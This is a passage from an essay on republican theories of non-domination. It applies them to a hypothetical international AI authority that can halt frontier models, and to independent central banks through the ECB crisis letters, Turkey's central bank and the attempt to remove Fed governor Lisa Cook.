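Republicans have two ways to make a chain of controllers loop back. In one, the chain returns to the people subject to the power. Voters control a legislature, the legislature controls the regulator, and the regulator's decisions affect the voters. Hands-off control is enough at each link if it works. Pettit's *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* argues that, of three ways to base a state's legitimacy on people's will, only control ensures that the state does not dominate individuals.

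The chain of delegation works only if the officials along it do not collude to break it, for example by agreeing to hide a regulator's mistakes from voters, and if voters do not combine against a minority among them. A member of a permanent minority shares control over the officials with all the other voters and cannot hold them to account alone.

Pettit's answer to her is the tough-luck test, under which people who share control equally can attribute a defeat to bad luck. Pettit now adds that a decision can pass the test even if hostile officials made it, provided a properly working system would have produced the same result. This is reasonable in theory but hard to apply, because a firm that has lost its licence would have to know what fair-minded officials would have done in its case.

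The other way is to arrange the bodies in a circle, so that each answers to another. A court can strike down the regulator's orders, the legislature can change the court's powers, and an independent prosecutor can investigate the legislators. Republicans traditionally called this a mixed constitution. Pettit thinks a state probably needs "mutually checking centers of power", including at least independent judges, to make it unable to single people out.

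A circle fails if all the bodies that could stop an abuse agree to allow it. Guillery objects that dividing power makes such an agreement unlikely but not impossible, and republicans hold that a kindly master still dominates, however unlikely he is to interfere. Simpson's masters illustrate the danger. If a company is safe only while one of three bodies refuses to join the others, and two have already turned against it, the company is at the mercy of the third.

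Even so, the company is better off than under a single body that could act alone. Its enemies have to win over people with different jobs and different employers, and each attempt risks exposure. This protection weakens if the same government appoints all three bodies, or if their members expect to work for one another later.

A circle can also leave out the people it is meant to protect, as the medicines regulator and the tribunal of pharmacologists left out the patients. Yang quotes Hannah Arendt's description of bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", a system in which no one can be held responsible, and that description would fit a badly designed circle. Pettit therefore combines the circle with the chain, so that bodies check one another under a constitution that the people uphold. The circle can act quickly in a single case, and the chain gives the people affected a way to change the circle.

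### Four questions

Even if no institution removes domination completely, some leave people with less of it than others. Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible. They ask for enough that people can look others in the eye without reason to fear their power. In describing Pettit's account of degrees, Simpson lists which choices a power covers, how easily its holder can interfere and how much the choices matter. These points suggest four questions to ask before and after a government delegates a decision:

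- Who is subject to the power?
- Which of their choices does it cover, and how important are they?
- How easily could its holder use it without anyone stopping them?
- How hard would it be to take the power back?

Delegation reduces domination for someone if at least one answer improves for them and none gets worse. It merely moves domination if a new holder has the same power over the same people and is no easier to restrain. When some answers improve and others get worse, no formula can add them up, so people have to judge which matter most to them.

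Suppose an AI developer's home government can restrict its models by private letter, as the US government did in June 2026. A group of states creates an international AI authority that can inspect the developer and halt any model above a set level of capability. The member states elect its board, a tribunal can reverse its orders, and any state may leave after a year's notice. The home government keeps its existing powers. Another country, which has no frontier developer but whose hospitals and banks use the models, also joins.

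| | The developer | Its home state | The bystander country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has power over it before | The home government | No outside body | The developer and the home government |
| Who has power over it afterwards | The home government and the authority | The authority | The developer, the home government and the authority |
| Choices the authority affects | Whether to train or release its most capable models | Whether to let those models run on its territory | Whether to go on using a model that the authority halts |
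| Who could stop the authority misusing its power | The tribunal | The tribunal, or the board if enough members agree | The tribunal, or the board if enough members agree |
| How it could escape the authority | Only if its home state leaves | By leaving after a year | By leaving, though a halt would still cut off its supply |

The developer's position gets worse. Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of an organisation matters only because of the individuals in it, but even on that assumption, the developer's staff and owners are now exposed to the authority as well as the home government, which is as dangerous to them as before. Delegation here adds to domination rather than removing or moving it. If the treaty stopped the home government from acting alone on the models it covers, the developer would exchange a government that could act overnight for an authority that covers fewer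 models and whose orders it could appeal. That would reduce domination if the tribunal was quick and its members were independent of the board.

For the home state, the authority is a new outside power over an important industry. Other governments will sometimes outvote the state, and its people cannot vote those governments out. But the state can take its power back by leaving, so the authority dominates it only mildly. Lovett and Pettit set aside the possibility that international institutions might control states, so they do not explain in their reply to Simpson what would make such control safe.

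The bystander country had the least control at the start. The developer or its home government could cut off the country's hospitals from the developer's models, and the developer could release a model that helped criminals attack the country's banks. The authority gives the country a vote and some protection, because it can block such a release. But it cannot make the developer supply the hospitals, and its own orders could also cut them off. The country is therefore less subject to domination over dangerous releases, but somewhat more subject to it over access.

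The bystander's protection also depends on the home state remaining a member. The home state's ability to leave keeps the authority from dominating it, but also leaves the bystander relying on the home state's goodwill, which is the third-party problem again. A longer notice period for withdrawal would protect the bystander better but bind the home state more tightly, so no period can suit both perfectly.

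Some people in the bystander country may never use AI, and it is less obvious that a foreign developer can dominate them. The philosopher Gerald Gaus raised a similar question about a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept some nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. Gaus thought it absurd to say that strangers who had never heard of the general became freer when he gave the missiles up. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that they did become freer, because the general could have fired the missiles and no institution made him take strangers' interests into account. Lovett, by contrast, holds that domination requires a social relationship in which each party has to consider what the other will do.

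If the general does dominate strangers, so does a developer that is free to release a model it knows to be dangerous. But *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* counts only interference that comes from intentional action. On that view, a model that escaped through an unforeseen fault might do enormous harm without anyone having dominated its victims. An authority that prevented such accidents could save many lives without reducing domination, so a good safety record would not answer the republican objection.

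### What would settle the dispute

Republicans could settle part of the disagreement by defining their terms more precisely. They would have to say whether a person is free when others reliably control a power on her behalf or only when she shares in that control, and how much protection is enough. *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen 2023) concludes that republican freedom may be possible but that its requirement of protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

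Other parts of the disagreement depend on facts. Simpson believes good institutions make people less likely to combine against someone but leave them just as able to do so. He calls it "a triumph of governance" when such attacks are unlikely. Lovett and Pettit agree, but they think governments achieve this by making it harder for people to combine, which removes some of that ability.

A regulator that never tries to abuse its power looks the same whether or not anyone could have stopped it, so years without abuse cannot show who is right. Better evidence would come from cases in which officials wanted to abuse a power, or a government tried to bend a regulator to its own ends. Investigators would need to find out whether the checks stopped them, and whether the bodies meant to restrain one another joined forces instead. They would also need to know how long it took to reverse the decision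 or take the power back, and whether the people affected could start that process themselves or had to wait for someone else to help.

Evidence of this kind would not refute Guillery, who argues that the state is no better at preventing domination than an imaginary society of perfectly moral people. But he accepts that a state may protect freedom among people as they are. Regulators may do so too, so the case for any particular regulator has to rest on how it and its controllers behave under pressure.

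## Who must hold the control: states or individual people

A parliament that dislikes what its electoral commission is doing can pass a law to change the commission's instructions. An international AI authority would have no world legislature above it. To change its mandate, the states that created it would have to amend a treaty, which is usually slow. Amending the United Nations Charter, for instance, requires the agreement of two thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and the last amendment took effect in 1973. If a treaty requires every member to agree to an amendment, a single state can block it.

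If a state that cannot change the treaty can still leave it, the authority seems to dominate that state only mildly. Pettit doubts that this right to leave is worth much. He argues that once a government has joined a major international body, leaving on its own becomes so damaging that it is no longer feasible. That is too strong as a general claim, since Britain left the European Union. But Britain took more than three and a half years after the referendum to leave, and few poorer countries could bear the damage.

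Leaving a frontier AI authority may also be pointless, because a country that quits is still exposed to any dangerous model a neighbour releases and still loses access to any foreign model the authority halts.

Control over the authority must therefore come mostly from people or governments who stay inside the arrangement. Pettit thinks governments should hold this control on their citizens' behalf, but the philosopher James Bohman thinks individuals need some of it themselves.

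### Pettit's case for control by states

Pettit's *Legitimate International Institutions* (2010) starts from the idea that international agencies can dominate states in the same way that states can dominate individuals. Democratic control helps to make a state legitimate in its dealings with its citizens. Pettit argues that to help make an agency legitimate in its dealings with states, the states should control it on equal terms, provided that each represents its own people. If a Kenyan shared control of her government with other Kenyans, and her government shared control of an international AI authority with other governments, she would then control the authority indirectly.

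Pettit's earlier paper on the international domain defended a more optimistic version. International officials are almost never elected, and he thinks electing them would not be feasible. Even officials whom governments appoint often have to answer to the institution rather than to their own government, because otherwise the institution could not do its job. Pettit thinks this matters less if people can also control officials by contesting what they do, though it would be a scandal if democracy consisted only of elections. Governments have good reason to look for projects that benefit them all, and fixed terms of office make it hard for a clique to entrench itself.

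If states held the control, the governments that set up the authority would contest its decisions. They write its mandate, which sets the grounds on which anyone may criticise it. They can insist that it publish its reasoning, and they can design an appeals procedure that they all trust. Pettit expects them to do this better than citizens do at home, because there are fewer governments than citizens and each has more power to persuade. If the authority halted a model that Kenyan hospitals relied on, Kenya's government could appeal and look for allies among the other members. A government that did nothing would have to explain itself to its own parliament and press. Pettit also relies on international campaign groups, which need public support to survive and can object publicly when governments stay silent.

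He adds the political scientist Giandomenico Majone's argument that the European Commission regulates so many companies that no single firm or industry can easily capture it. That argument applies poorly to frontier AI, because an authority would regulate perhaps a dozen developers and depend on them for much of its information.

Pettit says that his requirements can be met by any international institution "that is not dominated by a particular country or group of countries". This condition is the larger difficulty for an AI authority, which would be unusually likely to fail it from the first day because most leading developers are in the United States and China.

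### Bohman's case for individual standing

Bohman's objection would remain even if all states were equally powerful. In *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010), a summary of his own book, he contrasts the citizen with the slave. An enlightened master may ask a slave for her opinion, but only a citizen can raise an issue herself. Bohman concludes that people need the power to start a public deliberation as well as to reply when consulted. He treats this as part of a "democratic minimum", below which institutions cannot be relied on to become more just.

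Bohman thinks Pettit's 1997 test, that power should track people's interests, is too weak because officials could pass it even if the people under them had no way to raise a claim. Pettit's later definition partly answers this by requiring control. But if only governments can appeal against the authority, a Kenyan doctor with a complaint still needs a minister to raise it, and the minister may give priority to other requests to the authority or to the country where the developer is based.

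An example from Pettit shows what individual standing can add. Tasmania, an Australian state, kept laws against gay men into the 1990s, apparently with majority support. The federal government overrode those laws using a United Nations convention it had signed. Pettit argues that Tasmania's parliament lost some power but the men it had treated unfairly gained some, and that the international agreement therefore made Tasmania more democratic in the sense he cares about.

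He does not mention that the case began when Nicholas Toonen, a gay activist from Tasmania, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1991, the year Australia agreed to let individuals do so. The committee found in Toonen's favour in 1994 but could not force Australia to act, so he still depended on the federal government's goodwill. He did not, however, need any government's permission to start the case. If only states could have complained, another country's government would have had to take up the cause of a small group of Tasmanians.

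Bohman argues for many overlapping political communities, which he calls *demoi* (Greek for "peoples"), rather than a world government. His reason resembles the regress of controllers. American cities have only the powers their states permit, so the states dominate them. Merging a city and its suburbs into a self-governing region might help, but the region would have neighbours of its own, and governing relations with them would require a still larger unit. Bohman sees no natural place to stop, so he proposes that citizens of each community be able to put items on the others' agendas. He says people in the European Union can claim their human rights against both their own state and the Union.

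Applied to AI, this might mean that if enough Kenyans signed a petition, the authority would have to investigate how a model fails in Swahili. But people who can put an item on the agenda still don't control the result. Bohman knows this, and complains that residents of American cities cannot follow a proposal through to a decision either. He is much clearer about how people could start the process than about how millions of them could share in the final decision.

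If the authority lets anyone it affects bring a claim, developers, who have the best lawyers, will bring claims too.

### What makes a state free

Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni share some of Bohman's worries but want to strengthen states rather than bypass them. In a 2016 article they argued that a state can be legally sovereign without being free, a view Ronzoni restates in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (2024). A country may hold regular elections while its most important decisions are effectively made elsewhere, for example when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) demands harsh reforms in return for support.

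A corporation that might move its factories can also push a government to keep labour standards low or overlook violations. It often doesn't have to threaten to leave, because the government sees the risk and adjusts in advance. Ronzoni thinks companies can often mistreat their workers because they have already weakened the state that was supposed to protect those workers.

A state's dependence on a foreign AI developer is a problem for Pettit's chain of control. Suppose a small country's hospitals, tax office and banks all run on one American model. Its government is properly elected and has a full vote in the AI authority. When the authority considers a halt, the government may vote the way the developer wants because it fears losing access or paying more. An observer who checked only the voting rules would conclude that the country's citizens had an equal share of control.

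Ronzoni accepts that protecting states from this kind of pressure will take extensive international institutions, which must be strong enough to prevent the domination of states without taking over their powers. She borrows the term *demoicracy* for an arrangement in which peoples govern some matters together without merging into one people. Her economic model is Dani Rodrik's proposal for international rules that would limit some global market activity, perhaps through capital controls, so that national democracies can make their own choices. An AI authority built on these lines might guarantee small countries continued access to models they depend on, which would protect their independence more than a vote on halts would.

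In *A Republican Europe of States* (2019), Richard Bellamy argues that control over the European Union should rest mainly with national parliaments. He thinks the bargains governments make in Brussels on their peoples' behalf are legitimate because each government answers to a parliament at home, where voters know the parties and can follow the debate. He doubts that Europeans form a single people who could control a central government in the same way.

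The European Union gives national parliaments a small collective check on its legislation. They have eight weeks to object that a draft law deals with something better left to the member states. If enough of them object, the European Commission must review the draft. Parliaments reached the threshold three times between 2012 and 2016. The Commission withdrew a proposal about the right to strike, but went ahead with plans for a European prosecutor and for new rules on workers posted abroad. By Pettit's standard, this gives parliaments influence and perhaps a little control.

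Eight weeks would be far too long for an emergency halt, and parliaments could not easily debate classified test results. Parliaments are better placed to approve the authority's mandate, confirm appointments and question ministers about their votes. Bellamy's argument is also a reason not to treat "the state" as a single controller. President George W. Bush, for example, took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. If one leader can decide alone whether to stay in an AI authority, the legislature may have very little say over the authority even when the state controls it.

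### Three relations of domination

These writers are partly concerned with different kinds of domination. An international AI authority could dominate a state by giving it orders the state cannot contest. It could dominate people and firms inside a state by inspecting them or by halting a model they use. A strong state could also use the authority to dominate a weak one. Pettit's articles deal mostly with power over states, while Bohman is mainly concerned with people who cannot make themselves heard.

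A rule that reduces one of these forms of domination can easily increase another. Suppose the authority initially gives each state one vote, decides by simple majority and hears appeals only from governments. The table shows the probable effects of four changes to these rules.

| Change | Power over states | Power over people and firms | Power of strong states over weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that host frontier developers get a veto | Less over hosts, no less over others | Less over developers in host states | Greater |
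| Votes depend on financial contributions | Less over rich states, more over poor ones | Little change | Greater |
| People and firms can appeal to a tribunal | Little change | Less | Greater if only the richest developers can afford to appeal |
| States can leave at short notice | Less | Little change while their state remains a member | Greater, since strong states can threaten to leave |

The veto is the change governments are most likely to demand. The United States and China have the most to lose from a halt, and an authority without them could do little about the leading models. There is also a republican argument for giving them a veto. Without one, other governments could shut down an important American industry, and American voters could not remove those governments.

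A veto protects each host country only from the authority. If the United States had a veto and France did not, the authority could never halt an American model against the US government's wishes, but it could halt a French one if the United States gathered enough votes. Weaker countries would still have to obey the authority but could not use it against the states they most need protection from. A developer would have to persuade only its host government, which already hopes its country's companies will win.

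Weighted voting leads to a similar result. Bohman gives it as an example of democratic states dominating one another, and the IMF shows how long the advantage can last. The IMF's most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 per cent, so it can block them alone. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give emerging economies a larger share, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

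A better compromise might allow a group of states, but no single state, to block a halt. In the European Union's Council of Ministers, at least four countries, however large, must normally join together to block a law. Under a similar rule, the United States or China would have to persuade other states that a halt was unjustified in order to block it. The rule would work less well if those states depended on American or Chinese models, for the reason Ronzoni gives.

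Pettit's *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) offers a partial answer. It suggests that weaker states can protect themselves by combining. Thirty countries that buy AI services together are harder to punish than one. But they would have to trust one another not to accept private deals, which a developer or its government would have a strong incentive to offer.

### Governments that do not represent their people

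Pettit's chain has a gap where a government does not answer to its citizens. China has no competitive national elections, but it hosts some of the most important AI developers, so an authority would badly need it as a member. An equal vote for its government would give China's rulers a say over everyone else without giving Chinese citizens any control over the authority. If the other states exclude China, its citizens still have no control, and its developers remain outside the rules.

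Pettit holds that only states that represent their people have a valid claim not to be dominated from outside. A dictator who complains that foreigners are limiting his power is objecting to losing something he uses to dominate others.

Dorothea Gädeke disputes this view in *The Domination of States* (2016). She argues that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, even when the state does not represent them, because outsiders then have power over the people's ability to shape their own state. Suppose an authority run by democracies could dictate AI policy to an autocracy. If the people later overthrew their ruler, their new government would still have to take orders on AI from abroad. Gädeke also denies that outsiders can make up for this by improving individuals' lives in the meantime, since the outsiders would still hold that power. She concludes that the international order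 should recognise every state as a member.

Her argument is a good reason not to place such countries under an authority in which they have no voice, but it does not show that their rulers speak for their citizens. A country can have a seat, and its citizens can have a way to complain about what the authority does or what their own government does through it. They might need to complain, for example, if their government asked through the authority for incident reports that would identify dissidents who use a foreign model.

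People living under autocrats have the most to gain from individual standing, but they may be the least able to use it, because a citizen who takes a complaint to an international tribunal may be arrested when she gets home. Campaign groups abroad could complain for her, or the tribunal could keep her name secret, though secrecy would make her evidence harder to test. Pettit trusts campaign groups partly because they depend on members and donations, but an autocrat can cut off both inside his own country.

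Someone would also have to decide which governments are representative, and many hold elections that are only partly fair. If the authority's existing members judged each case, powerful states could exclude rivals and admit friendly autocrats, so a rule meant to protect citizens from their rulers would increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Admitting every state and giving individuals a separate route avoids this, but it also lets unelected rulers vote.

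### What would decide between the two views

The two sides agree on more than their labels suggest. Ronzoni says republicans must be cosmopolitans at the most basic moral level, because everyone has a claim against everyone else not to be dominated. She defends states because she thinks people can keep watch over a government of manageable size but not over a world republic. *Free states for free citizens!?* places her and Laborde among those who want international institutions under state control, and looks for a position between them and the cosmopolitans. If states matter mainly because they protect people, how well they do so is a question of fact.

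Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, thinks that both sides overemphasize non-domination. He argues that the republican tradition is biased towards the existing order of states because it has traditionally held that free institutions last only if citizens are virtuous and patriotic. If so, a right of individual complaint might decay because few people would feel loyal enough to a distant body to monitor it. Toonen's case suggests that a few determined people may be enough to start a challenge, although a national government, answerable to a national electorate, had to complete it.

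Better evidence would come from cases in which a government had a reason not to help. Only governments can bring disputes at the World Trade Organization, whereas individuals can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights. Researchers could check how often governments drop a citizen's good complaint to avoid offending an ally, and whether people who bring their own cases get a remedy in time. They would also need to know who these people are. If most of the successful claimants were large companies, Bohman's proposal would lose much of its appeal for AI, unless the authority paid for poorer claimants to be heard.

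Who must hold the control may also depend on what the authority is allowed to do. The institution that leaders proposed in September 2026 would leave governments to make most of the decisions that affect people directly, so control by states, with parliaments watching their ministers, might be enough. An authority that could enter a company's premises or halt a model would act directly on people and firms, so they would need a way to challenge it that did not depend on their government's willingness to help. States would still have to control its mandate, because nobody else can yet do that on behalf of whole peoples.

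## What independent central banks show

Researchers know central banks better than any other insulated body. Central banks' decisions affect almost everyone, since a builder can lose his job or a family its house when interest rates rise. Governments have also tried many times to influence those decisions, so central banks are a good place to look for evidence of how checks work under pressure.

### The temptation to inflate

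Suppose unions and employers agree wages for the year expecting prices to hardly rise. If the government then cuts interest rates and prices rise faster, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and employers hire more people, which is attractive before an election. But people learn to expect this and ask for higher wages in advance, so the country ends up with the inflation and none of the extra jobs. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because once people believe a government's promise of low inflation, the government gains by breaking it. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) traces the formal version to Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983.

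In a simple model of the trap, π is inflation in per cent and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The government's score is 4(π − πᵉ) − π²/2, so it gains when inflation is higher than people expected and loses from inflation itself.

| | Government delivers 0% | Government delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | +8 |
| People expect 4% | −16 | −8 |

Whatever people expect, the government scores eight points more by delivering 4 per cent inflation than by delivering none. People can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent and the country scores −8, although everyone would prefer a score of 0. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If she dislikes it twice as much, she chooses 2 per cent, and the country's score on the public's scale improves to −2.

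In republican terms, a central banker who refuses to inflate does not dominate the public, because she is like a friend entrusted with someone's car keys until morning. The comparison is less reassuring for an unemployed builder who would have accepted more inflation in return for work and never agreed to the constraint. Yang's concern that different groups may agree only loosely on the purpose of central banks applies to him.

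In *Central Bank Independence*, Palley (2019) rejects both steps of the argument that governments are prone to inflation and that independence is the cure. Dziuda and Pflueger (2025) accept that politicians want to be re-elected, but in their model a central bank that is tough on inflation improves the governing party's chances of re-election, so governments choose tougher central bankers than would be best for society. If that is right, politicians still have a conflict of interest after they give up control of interest rates, because they choose who sets the rates.

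### Central bankers' careers

The economic argument treats central bankers as neutral technicians, or at least as people whose preferences the government has chosen well. Adolph tested this in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013), using statistics from dozens of central banks in rich and developing countries. He recorded where central bankers had worked before joining the bank and compared the results under boards of different composition. People form their views and make contacts in their earlier jobs, and these jobs also strongly predict where central bankers go next (Adolph, *Central banker careers and inflation in industrial democracies*, 2013).

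Boards with many former private financiers delivered lower inflation than boards with many former public officials. In countries with weak labour movements, such as the United States and Britain, they also delivered higher unemployment.

Adolph gives two reasons. People who have worked in finance learn to care more about inflation, and many central bankers hope to move on to a well-paid job in finance or a senior post in government. He calls these possible employers "shadow principals". They have no legal authority over central bankers, but central bankers have a reason to please them. In a later essay, *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*, he argues that legal independence strengthens this influence by leaving officials freer to act on their own preferences.

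Careers may not explain the whole pattern, because a government that wants low inflation can appoint bankers to get it. Adolph himself thinks governments influence policy this way. For a neo-republican, this is very different from the influence of an investment bank that may hire a governor in three years. The government answers to voters, so its influence gives them a weak form of control, whereas nobody elected the bank.

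The same essay looks at who loses when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raises interest rates. Adolph examined the five times between 1977 and 2004 when it began a significant round of increases. On average, the real incomes of the poorest fifth of households grew by 0.5 per cent in the year before, compared with 2.4 per cent for the richest fifth. In the year the increases began, the poorest were catching up, with growth of 1.7 per cent, but a year later their growth had fallen back to 0.6 per cent. Adolph acknowledges that five episodes in one country cannot prove that the Fed caused this. Still, they make it hard to describe interest rates as a technical question with no losers.

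Adolph also suspects that a capable central bank can weaken a legislature. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed created huge amounts of money to buy assets, a policy called quantitative easing, while many elected governments did little or cut spending. He asks whether they would have acted if nobody else had been there to rescue the economy. This is a version of Markell's worry about usurpation, but Adolph offers it only as a question, and nobody can check what governments would have done without central banks.

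Much of the evidence people need to challenge such a policy comes from the central banks. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2020) compared research by central bank staff with research by academics and found that the central bank papers reported larger effects of quantitative easing on output and inflation. The staff may know more, but a critic who has to rely on their figures is at a disadvantage.

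Independent central banks are also in regular contact with their governments. Moser-Boehm's *Relations with government*, a chapter for the Bank for International Settlements that draws on its 2005 survey of central banks, gives practical reasons for this. Many central banks advise their governments, manage public debt or share the regulation of banks, and in some emerging markets investors want to see the two sides working together. Central Banking's *Over 25% of central banks pre-brief government on policy decisions* (2024) reports that 27.7 per cent of the 47 central banks surveyed told the president, prime minister or finance ministry about interest-rate decisions before publishing them. A minister who hears a decision a day early cannot change it, but regular meetings give ministers chances to persuade the central bank, which the builder does not have with its regulator.

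### The European Central Bank's mandate

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its treaty mandate is to keep prices stable and, as far as that allows, to support the European Union's general economic policies. The treaty forbids the bank to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence it.

Governments can change the ECB's mandate only if all 27 member states agree to the change and ratify it. The US Congress can change the Fed's mandate by ordinary law, as it did in 1977 when it told the Fed to pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices. Pettit's defence of insulated bodies requires a controller who could take the power back soon enough to matter. The Fed meets that condition fairly well, but the ECB barely meets it.

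This mattered most when the bank used powers other than setting interest rates. In November 2010 Ireland's banks were surviving on emergency loans from the Irish central bank, which the ECB's Governing Council could stop by a two-thirds vote. On 19 November the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to Ireland's finance minister, Brian Lenihan. He said the council would authorise more loans only if Ireland promised in writing to ask for an international rescue, cut its deficit, reform its economy and restructure its banks. Ireland applied for the rescue two days later.

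Talks about a rescue had already begun, so the letter may have changed little. But Irish people had no way to contest it. They voted out their government three months later but could do nothing about the ECB's Governing Council. The ECB refused to show the letter to a journalist, Gavin Sheridan, and refused again when the European Ombudsman urged it to release the letter. It published the letter in November 2014, after the *Irish Times* had obtained a copy. Trichet later declined to testify formally to the Irish parliament's banking inquiry because the ECB answers to the European Parliament, though he took questions from the inquiry's members at a public event in Dublin.

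On 5 August 2011 Trichet and Mario Draghi, the head of Italy's central bank, sent a similar letter to the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. They asked him to balance the budget a year earlier than planned, privatise local services, reform pensions and make it easier to dismiss workers, and they suggested he do much of it by emergency decree. Three days later the ECB began buying Italian government bonds, which made it cheaper for Italy to borrow. The letter did not offer bond purchases in return for the reforms, but Berlusconi almost certainly understood the connection. Parliament passed an austerity package on 14 September. The public did not see the letter until 29 September, when the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* printed it.

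The ECB controlled something Italy could not do without, and used it to influence decisions that belonged to Italy's parliament. Its defenders can say that an emergency lender is entitled to ask how the borrower will recover, and that the treaty forbids the bank to finance governments. Those arguments justify some conditions about budgets and banks, but they are weak grounds for telling a country how to change its employment law, a power voters had never delegated to a central bank.

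### Greece and the German court

Greek banks also depended on emergency loans in 2015, while the left-wing government of Alexis Tsipras negotiated with the country's creditors. On 27 June Tsipras called a referendum on their terms, and Greeks rushed to withdraw their money. On 28 June the ECB's Governing Council decided not to raise the limit on emergency loans. The government closed the banks and restricted withdrawals from cash machines to €60 a day. A week later 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms, but on 13 July Tsipras accepted a new deal at least as harsh. The ECB then raised the limit, and the banks reopened on 20 July.

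Greece could have challenged the decision at the EU's Court of Justice, but its banks would have run out of cash long before the judges ruled. Former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis and the German politician Fabio De Masi later sued for access to a legal opinion the ECB had commissioned about its powers over emergency loans. They lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020.

It is hard to say what a neutral central bank would have done. Such loans are only for solvent banks, and the solvency of Greece's banks was in doubt once the country's rescue programme was about to expire. Lending more would have helped Tsipras, and refusing to lend more helped the creditors, so unelected officials would affect the outcome of a political dispute either way.

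Germans had more success in challenging the bank. A group of citizens complained to Germany's constitutional court that the ECB had exceeded its mandate by buying more than €2 trillion of government bonds. The Court of Justice had approved the purchases in 2018, but on 5 May 2020 the German judges refused to follow that ruling. They held that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the benefits of the purchases against drawbacks such as the harm to savers and the effect on house prices. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB explained itself within three months.

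The ECB did not accept that a national court could give it orders. But in June its Governing Council discussed the balance of benefits and harms and published an account of the discussion. It also let Germany's central bank pass unpublished documents to the German government and parliament. On 2 July the parliament said it was satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission opened a case against Germany in 2021 for defying the Court of Justice, and dropped it after the German government gave assurances.

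German citizens therefore got better reasons for the policy but no change to it, much like the Americans in Seidenfeld's account whose successful challenges left an agency's decision largely intact. Few other countries' citizens could have used the same route as effectively. The ECB could not easily have run the programme without Germany's central bank, but a court in Cyprus that made the same threat would have had far less influence. If courts in every country tried this, the ECB would have different judges to satisfy in each, and citizens of strong states would in practice have more control over it than citizens of weak ones.

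### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the ECB can fairly object that these episodes come from the worst financial crisis in its history. In ordinary times the bank pursues a narrow goal and announces and explains its decisions. It has published accounts of its meetings since 2015, and its president answers questions in the European Parliament every quarter. The Court of Justice can annul its decisions, although the court sided with the bank in the two major disputes over bond purchases.

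They can also point to Turkey, where the president took control of the central bank. Between 2019 and 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three of its governors. The bank then cut rates while prices were rising quickly, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

Bolhuis and colleagues looked for the same pattern more widely in a study for the International Monetary Fund. They collected 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, and used news reports to decide which were political. They compared what happened after a political change with what happened elsewhere, allowing for earlier economic trends. They found that short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose after political changes. When the new governor also held unorthodox views, forecasters' long-term inflation expectations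 rose by one percentage point more than in comparable cases.

Economic growth also rose for a while, which fits the argument about temptation, since a president who takes over the central bank gets a short boom. Forecasters expected no lasting gain. The classification involves judgement, and most of the political changes happened in a few countries. Still, this is fairly strong evidence that political control of monetary policy does harm.

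The study also found that long-term inflation expectations were further above target in countries with frequent political changes of governor, but it found no such relationship with how independent a central bank was by law. This should worry people who rely on laws to protect independence.

None of this evidence directly answers the republican objection, because people can have low inflation and still live under a kindly master. It does show that some ways of controlling a central bank leave citizens worse off. But it supports insulation only for the decisions that the argument about temptation covers. That argument explains why ministers should not set interest rates before an election, but not why central bankers should decide how easily an Italian employer can dismiss someone.

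### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

A recent American dispute tests how well the law protects a central banker from a president who wants to replace her. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, a federal housing official, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence to get better mortgage terms. Within half an hour President Trump posted that she must resign, and five days later he wrote to dismiss her. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Cook denies the accusation and says that Trump wants lower interest rates.

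The law allows a president to remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause". The government argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices disagreed in *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, the same day as *Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a governor must be given some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Courts can then consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work.

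Part of Roberts's reasoning is close to the republican view of the kindly master. He wrote that if a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would know it, and the knowledge would weigh on him "as he decided what to say and how to vote". The president could therefore influence interest rates without dismissing anyone.

The ruling left Trump free to try again with a proper procedure. Roberts had mentioned that President Taft once convened a "committee of inquiry" before removing two officials. In October Trump set up a committee with the same name to investigate Cook, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook*. Its members are Trump's top economic adviser, his appointee to lead the federal agency on employment discrimination, and his choice for labour secretary. On 6 November Cook and the Justice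 Department jointly asked the judge to pause her lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

Eleven days later Cook refused to appear. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes her lawyer calling the panel a façade for "a predetermined decision". The committee has said it may hold her absence against her. It has set the hearing for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Cook was still in office at the start of December.

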